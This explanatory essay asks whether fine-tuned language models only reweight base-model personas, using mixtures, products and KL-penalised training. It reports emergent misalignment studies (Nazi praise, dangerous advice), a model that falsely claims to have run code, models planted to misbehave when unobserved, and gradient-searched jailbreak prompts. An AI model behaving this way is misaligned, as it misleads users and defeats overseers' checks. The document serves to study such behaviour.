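# Why fine-tuned language models can behave outside any mixture of their base model's personas

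## Base models, personas and fine-tuning

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Given a suitable opening, it will continue in the voice of a physicist, a bored teenager, an angry customer or another persona. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples or rewards of their choosing. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. How it affects the personas the base model could already produce is disputed.

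Suppose someone tries thousands of prompts on a base model, and the rudest character they find insults the user in 60 per cent of its replies. If fine-tuning changes only how much weight each character gets, the fine-tuned model can't exceed that rate, because a weighted average is never larger than its largest component. A rate of 80 per cent would therefore suggest that training had done something other than shift weight among the characters that prompts can reach, although the search might just have missed the right prompt. The model could still be writing characters, since the new one might be a recognisable person who is ruder than the rest.

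### Prediction, prompting and training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and pre-training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Sampling one token after another produces a whole reply, so the model defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over replies y to any text x.

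Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants too. A model that continues the story plausibly needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows.

Prompting a model does not change its weights. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning in the sense of probability theory. Given that the text in the prompt has occurred, the model estimates what text will follow. For example, a letter that opens with a complaint about a late parcel probably has an annoyed author, so annoyed sentences become more likely later in the letter.

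In-context examples are sample exchanges placed in a prompt before the real question. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Askell and colleagues, who turned a pre-trained model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats such examples as evidence that shifts how much weight a model gives each latent concept, and predicts that behaviour will change suddenly once there are enough examples.

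In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect inputs with the answers they want and adjust the model's weights to make each answer more probable given its input. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution moves away from the one it started with. Hubinger and colleagues hold that both methods, like prompting, can extract conditional distributions from a pre-trained model, though they are less sure that this is the best way to think about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

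Many of the relevant experiments begin from a model such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned into an assistant, so "starting model" is a better term than "base model". The difference matters because if nobody can prompt GPT-4o into some behaviour, the reason may be that OpenAI trained it to refuse. Its base model might easily have written a character who behaves that way.

### Personas and persona vectors

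A persona is a consistent pattern of character, belief and style that a model can simulate in text. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes personas as "types of people", but Marks and colleagues also count fictional robots and chatbots. The pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues, and Andreas, among others, proposed earlier versions of the idea. Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a statistical version, in which each document's author is a draw from a population of agents with different beliefs and desires. A model trained on all the documents has no fixed beliefs of its own, but the text so far narrows down which sort of agent could have written it.

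Some personality traits have a measurable counterpart inside a model. As a model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the average activations over responses that show a trait, minus the average over responses that do not. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also use the vector to measure the trait, by checking how far a model's activations lie along it.

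Marks and colleagues draw on work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found persona vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate. System prompts, in-context examples and training data all moved models along the same directions. Marks and colleagues take this as a reason to regard the effect of training as a form of conditioning. But a shared persona vector leaves open whether training moves a model further than any prompt can, because two causes can push a model different distances along the same direction.

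### The persona selection model and its strict form

Marks, Lindsey and Olah coined the term "persona selection model" for the view that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training (the fine-tuning that makes an assistant) "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who use an AI assistant are interacting mainly with that character, and they can predict the AI's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

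More formally, Marks and colleagues start from a distribution over personas that the model learned in pre-training. This distribution implicitly includes hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training episode, an input x with an answer y, counts as evidence. It adds weight to hypotheses under which the Assistant would have answered y and reduces the weight of those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the wording of a prompt still affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given conversation. A long enough run of examples in the prompt in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can outweigh what the model learned in training.

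Marks and colleagues separately describe an especially strict position, the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. On this view, a pre-trained model that is given some text implicitly maintains a distribution over hypotheses about where the text comes from, especially what sort of author wrote it. Fine-tuning on an answer raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted that answer, much as Bayes' rule would, and the fine-tuned model simply predicts text from the revised distribution. Marks and colleagues find this view "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence", partly because post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack.

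The strict view implies a mixture, and the derivation takes two lines. Number the hypotheses k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let pₖ(y | x) be the probability that an author of type k would answer x with y, and let wₖ be the weight that the model gives to that type. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The base model's prediction is then

p(y | x) = w₁p₁(y | x) + w₂p₂(y | x) + w₃p₃(y | x) + …

Fine-tuning on the examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on replaces each weight by a new one,

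wₖ′ ∝ wₖ · pₖ(y₁ | x₁) · pₖ(y₂ | x₂) · …

where the sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to sum to one. Only the weights have changed. Each pₖ is what it was before, and the fine-tuned model's prediction is again a weighted average of the same distributions.

A hypothetical example shows the ceiling on what conditioning can do. A base model contains only two authors, a polite one who is rude in 5 per cent of replies and a blunt one who is rude in 60 per cent, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Before fine-tuning, the model is rude 10.5 per cent of the time. A rude training example is twelve times as probable coming from the blunt author as from the polite one, so a single example raises the blunt author's weight to about 0.57 and the rate of rudeness to 36 per cent. A second example raises the rate to 57 per cent. Further rude examples bring it closer to 60 per cent but never above.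 A prompt given after training also conditions the model and can shift the weights again, but the rate still stays between 5 and 60 per cent.

Experimenters never observe the pₖ directly, only the behaviour that prompts bring out. Some author type might be so improbable in the base model that no prompt anyone tries will isolate it. Tests of the strict view therefore use the convex hull of promptable behaviours, which is the set of all their mixtures, and experimenters have to argue that they tried a wide enough range of prompts.

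The ceiling need not apply to the persona selection model, because in that model training "refines" personas as well as eliciting them. Eliciting a persona raises its weight, while refining one is naturally read as changing the persona itself, or some pₖ in the notation above. If training can change pₖ, the blunt author could become rude 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, places these refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas", without specifying how far outside that space they can fall.

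Marks and colleagues describe a case where reweighting personas could not be enough. No persona from pre-training knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools, yet post-trained models use it. If every hypothesis gives an answer zero probability, no choice of weights can produce that answer. They attribute the new ability to the model learning that the Assistant knows this syntax, and they state outright that the persona selection model does not rule out new capabilities. But knowing a syntax is different from having a disposition such as rudeness, and it is much less obvious whether training can extend dispositions in the same way. The broad account is compatible with either answer, which makes it much harder to refute than the strict one. If a fine-tuned model were ruder than any prompt could make the base model, that would count against "fine-tuning = conditioning"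 but not against "elicits and refines".

### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues published the result that did most to bring personas into discussions of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning of it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Its answers included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Broad harmful behaviour that results from this sort of narrow harmful training is now called emergent misalignment.

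The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that, according to Owain Evans, one of the researchers, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It also reports that variety in the training data mattered, since training on 500 unique examples produced little misalignment. The article describes two controls that helped to isolate the cause. One kept the same prompts but used secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had users request it for educational purposes. Neither control produced a misaligned model in the original tests.

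The second control was less conclusive than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. They saw the same pattern when they diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions, but 25 per cent of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string.

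Other groups have reproduced the basic effect, with large differences between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original study found the effect most pronounced in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and measured a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 on a test of general alignment. It also cites a study that found no effect from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, ran the experiment with matched secure-code controls on four starting models. They asked eight open-ended questions thirty times each and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

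| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did not lower the two GPT models' scores, so the vulnerabilities in the insecure code caused their entire drop. In the Qwen models, fine-tuning itself caused part of the drop, and Qwen3-235B lost 11 points after training on secure code.

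Reinforcement learning can have the same result. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in areas such as health and car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. Because a score carries far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that training may be drawing on something already present in the model. In GPT-4o they found an internal feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. In pre-training text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

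All this fits the persona selection model well. Marks and colleagues argue that a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, subversive or just sarcastic, so training on such code makes those personas more likely, along with their other traits. When the user has asked for insecure code, writing it is no evidence of malice. One objection is that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a Bayesian explanation would have fit equally well if the model had merely become sloppy. The explanation also came after the result, which should count against it slightly.

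The strict view also has trouble explaining how often the fine-tuned model misbehaves. A literal Bayesian update on six thousand examples would put nearly all the weight on whichever hypothesis predicted them best, almost regardless of how common each kind of author was to begin with. Yet in the insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about a fifth of the time. Perhaps the best hypothesis is an author who is malicious only occasionally, or perhaps each training example counts for much less than a full observation. Both explanations are consistent with a mixture of personas. A mixture with a fifth of its weight on a persona that always answers maliciously would produce the same rate, so this rate doesn't show whether fine-tuning only selects among personas or does something more. Answering that requires looking at how far training can push a single trait and which traits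 appear together in the same model.

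## How to test whether behaviour lies outside every mixture

To test the strict view, experimenters use prompts to bring out as many of the base model's behaviours as they can, then check whether any average of the results could match the fine-tuned model.

### The set of all mixtures

Choose a class of prompts, such as all instructions of up to fifty words, and number them c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. Let p(y | cₖ, x) be the probability that the base model answers question x with y when prompt cₖ comes first. A mixture of these prompts has the form

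q(y | x) = w₁p(y | c₁, x) + w₂p(y | c₂, x) + w₃p(y | c₃, x) + …

where the weights are never negative and sum to one. To sample from a mixture, an experimenter draws a prompt at random according to the weights and then lets the model answer. The convex hull of the class is the set of every distribution that some choice of weights produces.

Failing to reproduce a fine-tuned model with a single prompt is no evidence that it lies outside the hull, because a mixture of prompts may still reproduce it. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. They then tried to adapt the networks to sequences that each came from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20 per cent chance of heads and the other with an 80 per cent chance. No prompt they optimised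 gave the best possible predictions, but training the weights did. Flips that point strongly to one coin rule out the other, so a prompt cannot keep exactly those two possibilities open. But picking at random between two long prompts, one for each coin, would give very nearly the right distribution.

The hull contains distributions over answers, so a fine-tuned model can lie outside it even if the base model could write every one of its answers. Language models give every token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write any rude reply that its fine-tuned version writes, but it might not write rude replies most of the time. The claim that fine-tuned models are mixtures would be trivially true if each string counted as a persona that always writes that string, since any distribution is an average of such personas. Prompts that dictate the answer cause the same problem.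 A base model could imitate almost anything if the prompt said "Reply with the following sentence" and gave a different sentence for every question, so the class has to exclude such prompts.

An answer can have a low probability and still be reachable with the right prompt. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's reachable set as the outputs that some prompt, up to a given length, makes it produce. In experiments on three models, prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. But controlling one token is much easier than producing a disposition that holds over hundreds of questions.

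### The ceiling on a single trait

Suppose a judge, usually another language model, gives each answer a score for some trait. Let Sₖ be the average score under prompt cₖ over all the test questions. If the weights are the same for every question, the mixture's average score is

S(q) = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + …

and this cannot exceed the largest of the Sₖ. A fine-tuned model that scores higher than the best prompt is therefore outside the hull. The argument works for any score that the experimenter fixes in advance, whether it is a rating from 0 to 100 or a simple record of whether the answer contains an insult.

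On the strict view, however, the weights do change from question to question, because a question is evidence about what sort of text the model is reading. For example, one prompt might describe a bad-tempered chef who is rude in 90 per cent of answers about cooking and 10 per cent of answers about politics. Another might describe a bad-tempered pundit who is rude in 20 per cent of answers about cooking and 80 per cent of answers about politics. With equal numbers of questions on each subject, both prompts average 50 per cent, and so does every mixture with fixed weights. If the weights can vary, a mixture can put all its weight on the chef for cooking questions and on the pundit for political ones, which makes it rude in 85 per cent of answers. A fine-tuned model that is rude 70 per cent of the time is therefore ruder than either prompt's average but could still be a mixture. The stricter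 comparison takes the highest rate that any prompt reaches on each question and averages those rates.

The ceiling holds only for averages over ordinary samples, and some common practices break it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports how often a single answer from a model is harmful, and how often the most harmful of ten answers is harmful. The worst-of-ten figure is useful for finding rare harm, but a mixture can score higher on it than any of its prompts does alone. Suppose one prompt always produces harmful answers to half the questions and never to the rest, and another prompt does the reverse. Each prompt scores 50 per cent, both on single answers and on the worst of ten. If the experimenter picks one of the two prompts at random before each answer, every question gets a harmful answer half the time,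 and the worst of ten is harmful 99.9 per cent of the time.

Sampling at a low temperature can make a mixture show a behaviour more often than any of its personas does. At temperature one, a model draws tokens with the probabilities it has computed. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and at zero the model always picks the top one. Suppose two personas answer a question with a single word. Both give a particular insult with probability 0.4, and otherwise one says "Certainly" and the other says "Naturally". At temperature zero, neither persona is ever rude. In an equal mixture, the insult keeps its probability of 0.4 but each polite word drops to 0.3, so at temperature zero the mixture is always rude. Experimenters who want to treat the highest rate among the personas as a ceiling for the mixture should sample at temperature one and keep the improbable tokens.

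### Combinations of traits

A model's profile across several traits can lie outside every mixture of personas even when each trait alone is within range. Suppose the base model contains two personas. The saint never gives harmful advice and always describes itself as safe. The candid villain always gives harmful advice and never describes itself as safe. After fine-tuning, the model gives harmful advice 80 per cent of the time and describes itself as safe 90 per cent of the time. A mixture of the two personas could produce either figure alone, since they cover the whole range from 0 to 100 on both traits. But in any mixture with fixed weights, the two percentages add up to 100, and here they add up to 170.

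The sum of two scores is itself a score, so the ceiling on a single trait also applies to the sum. More generally, if the fine-tuned model's profile lies outside the hull of the prompts' profiles, some weighted sum of the traits is higher for the fine-tuned model than for every prompt, although some of the weights may have to be negative.

The result disappears if we add one more persona, a hypocrite that always gives harmful advice and always describes itself as safe. A mixture of 70 per cent hypocrite, 20 per cent saint and 10 per cent villain matches the fine-tuned model's figures exactly. The figures also match without the hypocrite if the weights vary by question, with the villain getting 80 per cent of the weight on requests for advice and the saint getting 90 per cent on questions about the model itself.

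An experimenter can rule out varying weights as an explanation by measuring both traits in one conversation. On the two-persona account, a model that has just given harmful advice must be speaking as the villain, and the villain will say no when the user asks whether the model is safe. If the model instead calls itself safe, it cannot be a mixture of the two personas, whatever the weights. Only something like the hypocrite would give both answers. This profile is plausible, since Weckauff and colleagues describe models that produce harmful answers while identifying as aligned.

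So the search should concentrate on prompts for the missing combination, and these may be hard to find. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that models were harder to steer towards personas whose traits rarely occur together. Standard benchmarks will not always help. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 persona dimensions but labelled each statement in its dataset for only one, so it could not measure how traits combine.

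### How varied the answers are

The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

H(q) = −Σ q(y | x) log q(y | x)

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its components' entropies. The excess comes from disagreement between the components. A mixture therefore cannot be less varied than its least varied component, and if fine-tuning makes a model more repetitive than every prompt does, the model has left the hull.

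Fine-tuned assistants produce much less varied text than base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. It was two to five times lower overall in the fine-tuned assistants than in their base models, and at the start of an answer it could drop by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2. But a base model's branching factor also fell rapidly when it continued from a short opening in the style of an assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning steers the model towards narrow continuations already available in the base model.

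A mixture can easily pass the entropy test, because one prompt with very uniform answers is enough, and "Answer only yes" will nearly always work. The test is stronger if the answers must also match the fine-tuned model's in other ways, such as rudeness and coherence. Entropy can also be mismeasured. Yang and colleagues warn that a simple estimate from limited samples is too low, because it misses rare continuations. If this happens only for the fine-tuned model, the model will look more repetitive than it is and may seem to lie outside the hull.

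### Mixing whole answers and mixing tokens

Suppose persona A always writes "aa" and persona B always writes "bb". If the model picks one persona at the start, with equal chances, it writes "aa" half the time and "bb" half the time. If it picks again for each letter, it writes "ab" a quarter of the time, although neither persona ever would. On the strict view, a single author is behind the whole text, so the model mixes whole answers.

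A model that writes one token at a time can still mix whole answers, as long as the personas' weights change as it writes. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) show in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that this update has the same form as the update on training examples, with the text written so far as the evidence. Once the first letter is "a", persona B's weight is zero and the second letter has to be "a" as well.

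A mixture that averages the personas' probabilities at each token, with fixed weights, can score higher on a trait than any single persona. Suppose one persona always answers AA, another always answers BB, and the trait is using both letters. Each persona scores zero, and so does any mixture that picks one persona for the whole answer, but picking a persona afresh for each letter, with equal odds, scores 50 per cent. A trait score above every persona's therefore rules out a mixture of whole answers but not every kind of averaging. To rule out averaging at each token, the experimenter has to compare next-token probabilities after the same question and the same partial answer. If the fine-tuned model gives some token a higher probability than the base model does under any of the persona prompts, no weighted average of the base model's probabilities under those prompts can match it. Products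 of experts can exceed this limit because they multiply probabilities instead of averaging them.

The token comparison has the opposite weakness, because almost any fine-tuned model will fail it somewhere. A model could fail just by habitually opening with the same phrase, which would not be evidence about its character. Trait scores are cruder, but they measure something closer to what is in dispute.

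### Isolating one component with a prompt

Prompts are a good substitute for personas only if some prompt can isolate each persona. Wolf and colleagues prove that this is possible under certain conditions. They write a model's distribution over text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. They justify the split by pointing to the training data, which comes from many sources. Some sources are toxic and others polite, and one can sort them into two groups. Each sentence gets a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the model's average score is the weighted average of the two components' scores.

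The proof needs P₋ to be consistently bad, with an average score of at most γ (a negative number) whatever text comes before. It also needs the two components to remain distinguishable. On average, each new sentence from P₋ must add at least β to the logarithm of the odds that the text came from P₋. The theorem then guarantees that some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Rare components need only slightly longer prompts, because α enters through a logarithm. If α is about one in 500 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, five sentences are enough. Those values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues consider possible for Llama models.

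The method has been tried on Llama 2 13B chat. No one can extract a real component from a language model, so a copy of the model, fine-tuned to be disagreeable, was used in place of the component P₋. The original model was then given longer and longer prompts that the copy had written. After about three sentences, the original was also producing disagreeable statements, alongside others that avoided being disagreeable.

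This is a good reason to include samples of a fine-tuned model's own writing among the prompts. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuned models are mixtures, because using a fine-tuned model in place of a component assumes that it resembles one, which is what the tests are meant to check. The theorem is also narrower than its summary suggests. Wolf and colleagues write that prompts can trigger any behaviour with a finite probability, but the proof requires a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt, which excludes an ordinary author who is occasionally rude.

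### Which prompts to include

Any such result holds only for the class of prompts tested, and adding prompts can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. Testing can start with short instructions. Miehling and colleagues put statements such as "I like pushing people around" into a system prompt as principles for the model to follow, then asked it yes-or-no questions about the same trait. More statements generally moved the models further, though not always, and the more advanced models levelled off after fewer statements. Levelling off on one kind of prompt is only weak evidence of a limit, since another kind might move the model further.

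A prompt can also include the first words of the answer. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model can reason almost as well as its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning if the experimenter supplies the first two tokens of its answer. Different openings also changed how the model responded to safety-related requests. A search that varied only the text before the question would have missed these effects.

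It is harder to decide whether to include prompts found by optimisation. Gradient-based search swaps tokens one after another to make a chosen output more probable, and often produces gibberish. Marks and colleagues think such strings exploit bugs in the language model that distort its portrayal of the Assistant, much as intoxicating an author would distort a character. If they are right, a gibberish prompt does not reveal a persona, and it is fair to leave it out. But the claim that no prompt can match a fine-tuned model is better supported if optimised prompts fail too.

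Optimised prompts can also reach a high score without reproducing the behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a gradient search for system prompts to elicit dangerous advice on sports and finance. With the resulting prompts, the base model's dangerous answers were rarely believable, whereas fine-tuned models often wrote terse, reckless advice in the style of their training data. An experimenter who counted only dangerous answers might treat the two as equivalent, but scoring each answer for danger and believability together would separate them.

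Soft prompts are probably too powerful for this test. They are sequences of numerical vectors that an experimenter tunes directly, and they need not correspond to any words. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could make even an untrained network predict coin flips nearly as well as possible, at least for sequences of the length used in tuning. An untrained network has no personas to select from, so a behaviour that only a soft prompt can produce need not have been in the base model.

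### Searching for the best prompt

Finding one prompt that matches the fine-tuned model's trait score shows that a mixture can reach that score, but failing to find one does not conclusively show that no mixture can. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The paper's own test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, but a much larger automated search by another group had found prompts that trigger it. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

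Kane and colleagues propose a way to look for hidden behaviours without knowing the right prompt. They fine-tune a small random fraction of the trainable parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour, then compare the effect with that of training all the parameters. With 5 per cent of the parameters, Qwen reached 64 per cent of the full effect for pretending to run code, but none of it for angry outbursts or drug recommendations. Such results suggest which behaviours are worth a longer prompt search. But a behaviour that takes more parameters to learn may still be one that a prompt can produce. Gemma 3 27B needed at least a quarter of the parameters to learn to answer English questions in Greek, which a user could presumably get by asking.

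Errors by the judge can shift the ceiling in either direction. *Rainbow Teaming*, a 2024 project that automatically searched for prompts eliciting unsafe answers, used a reward model to decide which prompts to keep. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the reward model began to misclassify safe answers as unsafe, and the search filled its archive with prompts that did not work. In a hull test, such errors would set the ceiling too high and hide a real difference. If the judge instead overrates the style of the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model will seem to exceed a ceiling that it has not reached. One remedy is for people, or a second judge not used in the search, to rescore the winning prompts.

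Sampling noise also inflates the best score. Suppose a hundred prompts each produce rude answers half the time, and an experimenter collects ten answers from each. The chance that at least one prompt will show nine or more rude answers is about two in three. Collecting new answers from the winning prompt removes this bias, and using new questions guards against a prompt that works only on the questions used to find it. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text can steer a model, uses separate questions for search, validation and final evaluation.

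The scale sometimes leaves no room to detect a difference. If the best prompt already makes 99 per cent of answers harmful, the fine-tuned model can hardly exceed that rate, even if its answers are far more harmful. Miehling and colleagues found that some models were close to the end of the scale on certain traits before any prompting. It may help to measure severity, or to use harder questions on which the best prompt produces harmful answers less often.

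A fair search also gives prompting the same advantages as training. If fine-tuning used six thousand examples, the search should be able to use them too, both as examples in prompts and as a guide to writing instructions. It should try several kinds of prompt, including some that do not mention the trait, and continue until further effort stops raising the best score. It should cover both the base model and any instruction-tuned model that fine-tuning started from.

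Experimenters can test how well a prompt search finds behaviours by running it on models with planted ones. Kane and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of them left out obvious warnings of danger. Ten standard attacks, with a hundred answers each, brought out the bad behaviour no more often in these models than in controls without it. A search that misses a behaviour with a known trigger is too weak to support the claim that no prompt could produce what a fine-tuned model does.

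## Mixtures and products as models of fine-tuning

The ceilings on a mixture come from averaging the personas' probabilities. If the probabilities that several personas give to each answer are instead multiplied, and the results rescaled to sum to one, the combination can favour an answer far more strongly than any of the personas does. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews earlier work by statisticians comparing averaging and multiplying as ways to merge experts' forecasts.

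### Averaging and multiplying

Let p₁(y), p₂(y) and so on be the probabilities that different experts give to an outcome y. The linear opinion pool is their weighted average, in other words a mixture. The logarithmic opinion pool raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies:

p₁(y)^w₁ · p₂(y)^w₂ · … / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the results sum to one. The pool is called logarithmic because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Its weights, like a mixture's, are non-negative and sum to one. A product of experts has the same form, but its powers need not sum to one. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, sets every power to one, so the experts' probabilities are simply multiplied together. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016) treats this plain multiplication as a third method, separate from the mixture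 and the logarithmic pool.

Suppose two personas, a critic and a comedian, each respond to a bad poem with an earnest complaint, a mocking joke or a harmless pun.

| | Complaint | Mocking joke | Pun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Comedian | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 0.275 | 0.450 | 0.275 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.206 | 0.587 | 0.206 |
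| Plain product, rescaled | 0.099 | 0.802 | 0.099 |

Every mixture of the two personas makes the mocking joke 45 per cent of the time, whatever its weights. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives 0.025, 0.2025 and 0.025, and dividing these by their sum, 0.2525, gives the product. The joke's probability rises to 80 per cent because both personas make it fairly often, while each nearly rules out a different one of the alternatives.

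Sampling from a mixture means picking one persona at random for each answer, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) compares to choosing a dictator by lot. Hinton's procedure for sampling from a product is to draw an answer independently from each expert and repeat until all the answers match. The critic's and the comedian's answers would match about a quarter of the time, and four out of five matches would be the mocking joke.

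*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has a more extreme example, in which experts estimate which of three beds has a monster under it. The linear pool gives the third bed a probability of 49.98 per cent, and the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6 per cent. Two experts would produce these figures if each had nearly ruled out a different one of the first two beds. Linear pooling largely discards this information, because an outcome that one expert thinks nearly impossible still gets half of the probability that the other expert assigns to it.

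A logarithmic pool needs at least three outcomes to give one of them a probability outside the range of its experts' probabilities. With only two, its odds always lie between the experts' odds, so its probabilities lie between theirs as well. Plain multiplication can go outside the range even with two outcomes. If two experts each give a rude reply a probability of 0.6, their product gives it 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent. But squaring one expert's distribution and rescaling it would give the same result, as would sampling whole replies from that expert at a temperature of one half. A product can therefore give an outcome more probability than any of its components does, either because the components overlap on an outcome to which each alone gives little probability, or simply because its powers sum to more than one.

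Hinton was interested in products because mixtures work badly when data must satisfy many constraints at once. Specifying the shape, pose, expression and lighting of a face takes about 35 numbers. A mixture cannot be sharper than its individual models, and each of those must be vague for the mixture to cover all faces. In a product, each expert can constrain one property and leave most others open. For sentences, one expert could enforce tense agreement and another number agreement. Another of Hinton's examples is an expert that gives most strings of English words the same low probability, but a higher one to strings in which "shut" is followed at some point by "up". Because a product can be sharper than any of its experts, the rule that a mixture is at least as varied as its least varied component doesn't carry over to products, as the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) point out.

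The two pools also treat new evidence differently. A committee that learns a fact can pool its members' opinions and then apply Bayes' rule, or have each member apply Bayes' rule and then pool the results. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* shows that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer in both orders. With a linear pool, the answers agree only if the weights also shift towards the members who thought the fact more likely. The strict "fine-tuning = conditioning" view takes fine-tuning to be exactly this shift in weights. A mixture suits text written by one of several authors, where the evidence helps to identify which, while a product suits text that has to satisfy several requirements together.

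### Reward training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to a product. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far a distribution q has moved from a distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

It is zero when the two are identical, and it is large when q often produces answers that p makes improbable. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, training tries to maximise

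J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β D(q‖p)

where p is the base model and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from it. The best possible q is

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

so each answer's new probability is its old one times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log [q*(y)/p(y)] + β log Z. Substituting that into J(q) leaves

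J(q) = β log Z − β D(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is at its best, zero, only when q equals q*.

The polite and blunt authors from the earlier example are rude in 5 and 60 per cent of replies, and together they make the base model rude 10.5 per cent of the time. If a rude reply gets a reward of one and a polite reply gets zero, the optimum is rude 24 per cent of the time with β at 1, 46 per cent at 0.5 and 86 per cent at 0.25. The last figure is above 60 per cent, the highest rate any mixture of the two authors can reach. The reward favours rude replies over polite ones even within the blunt author's output, which changing the authors' weights cannot do.

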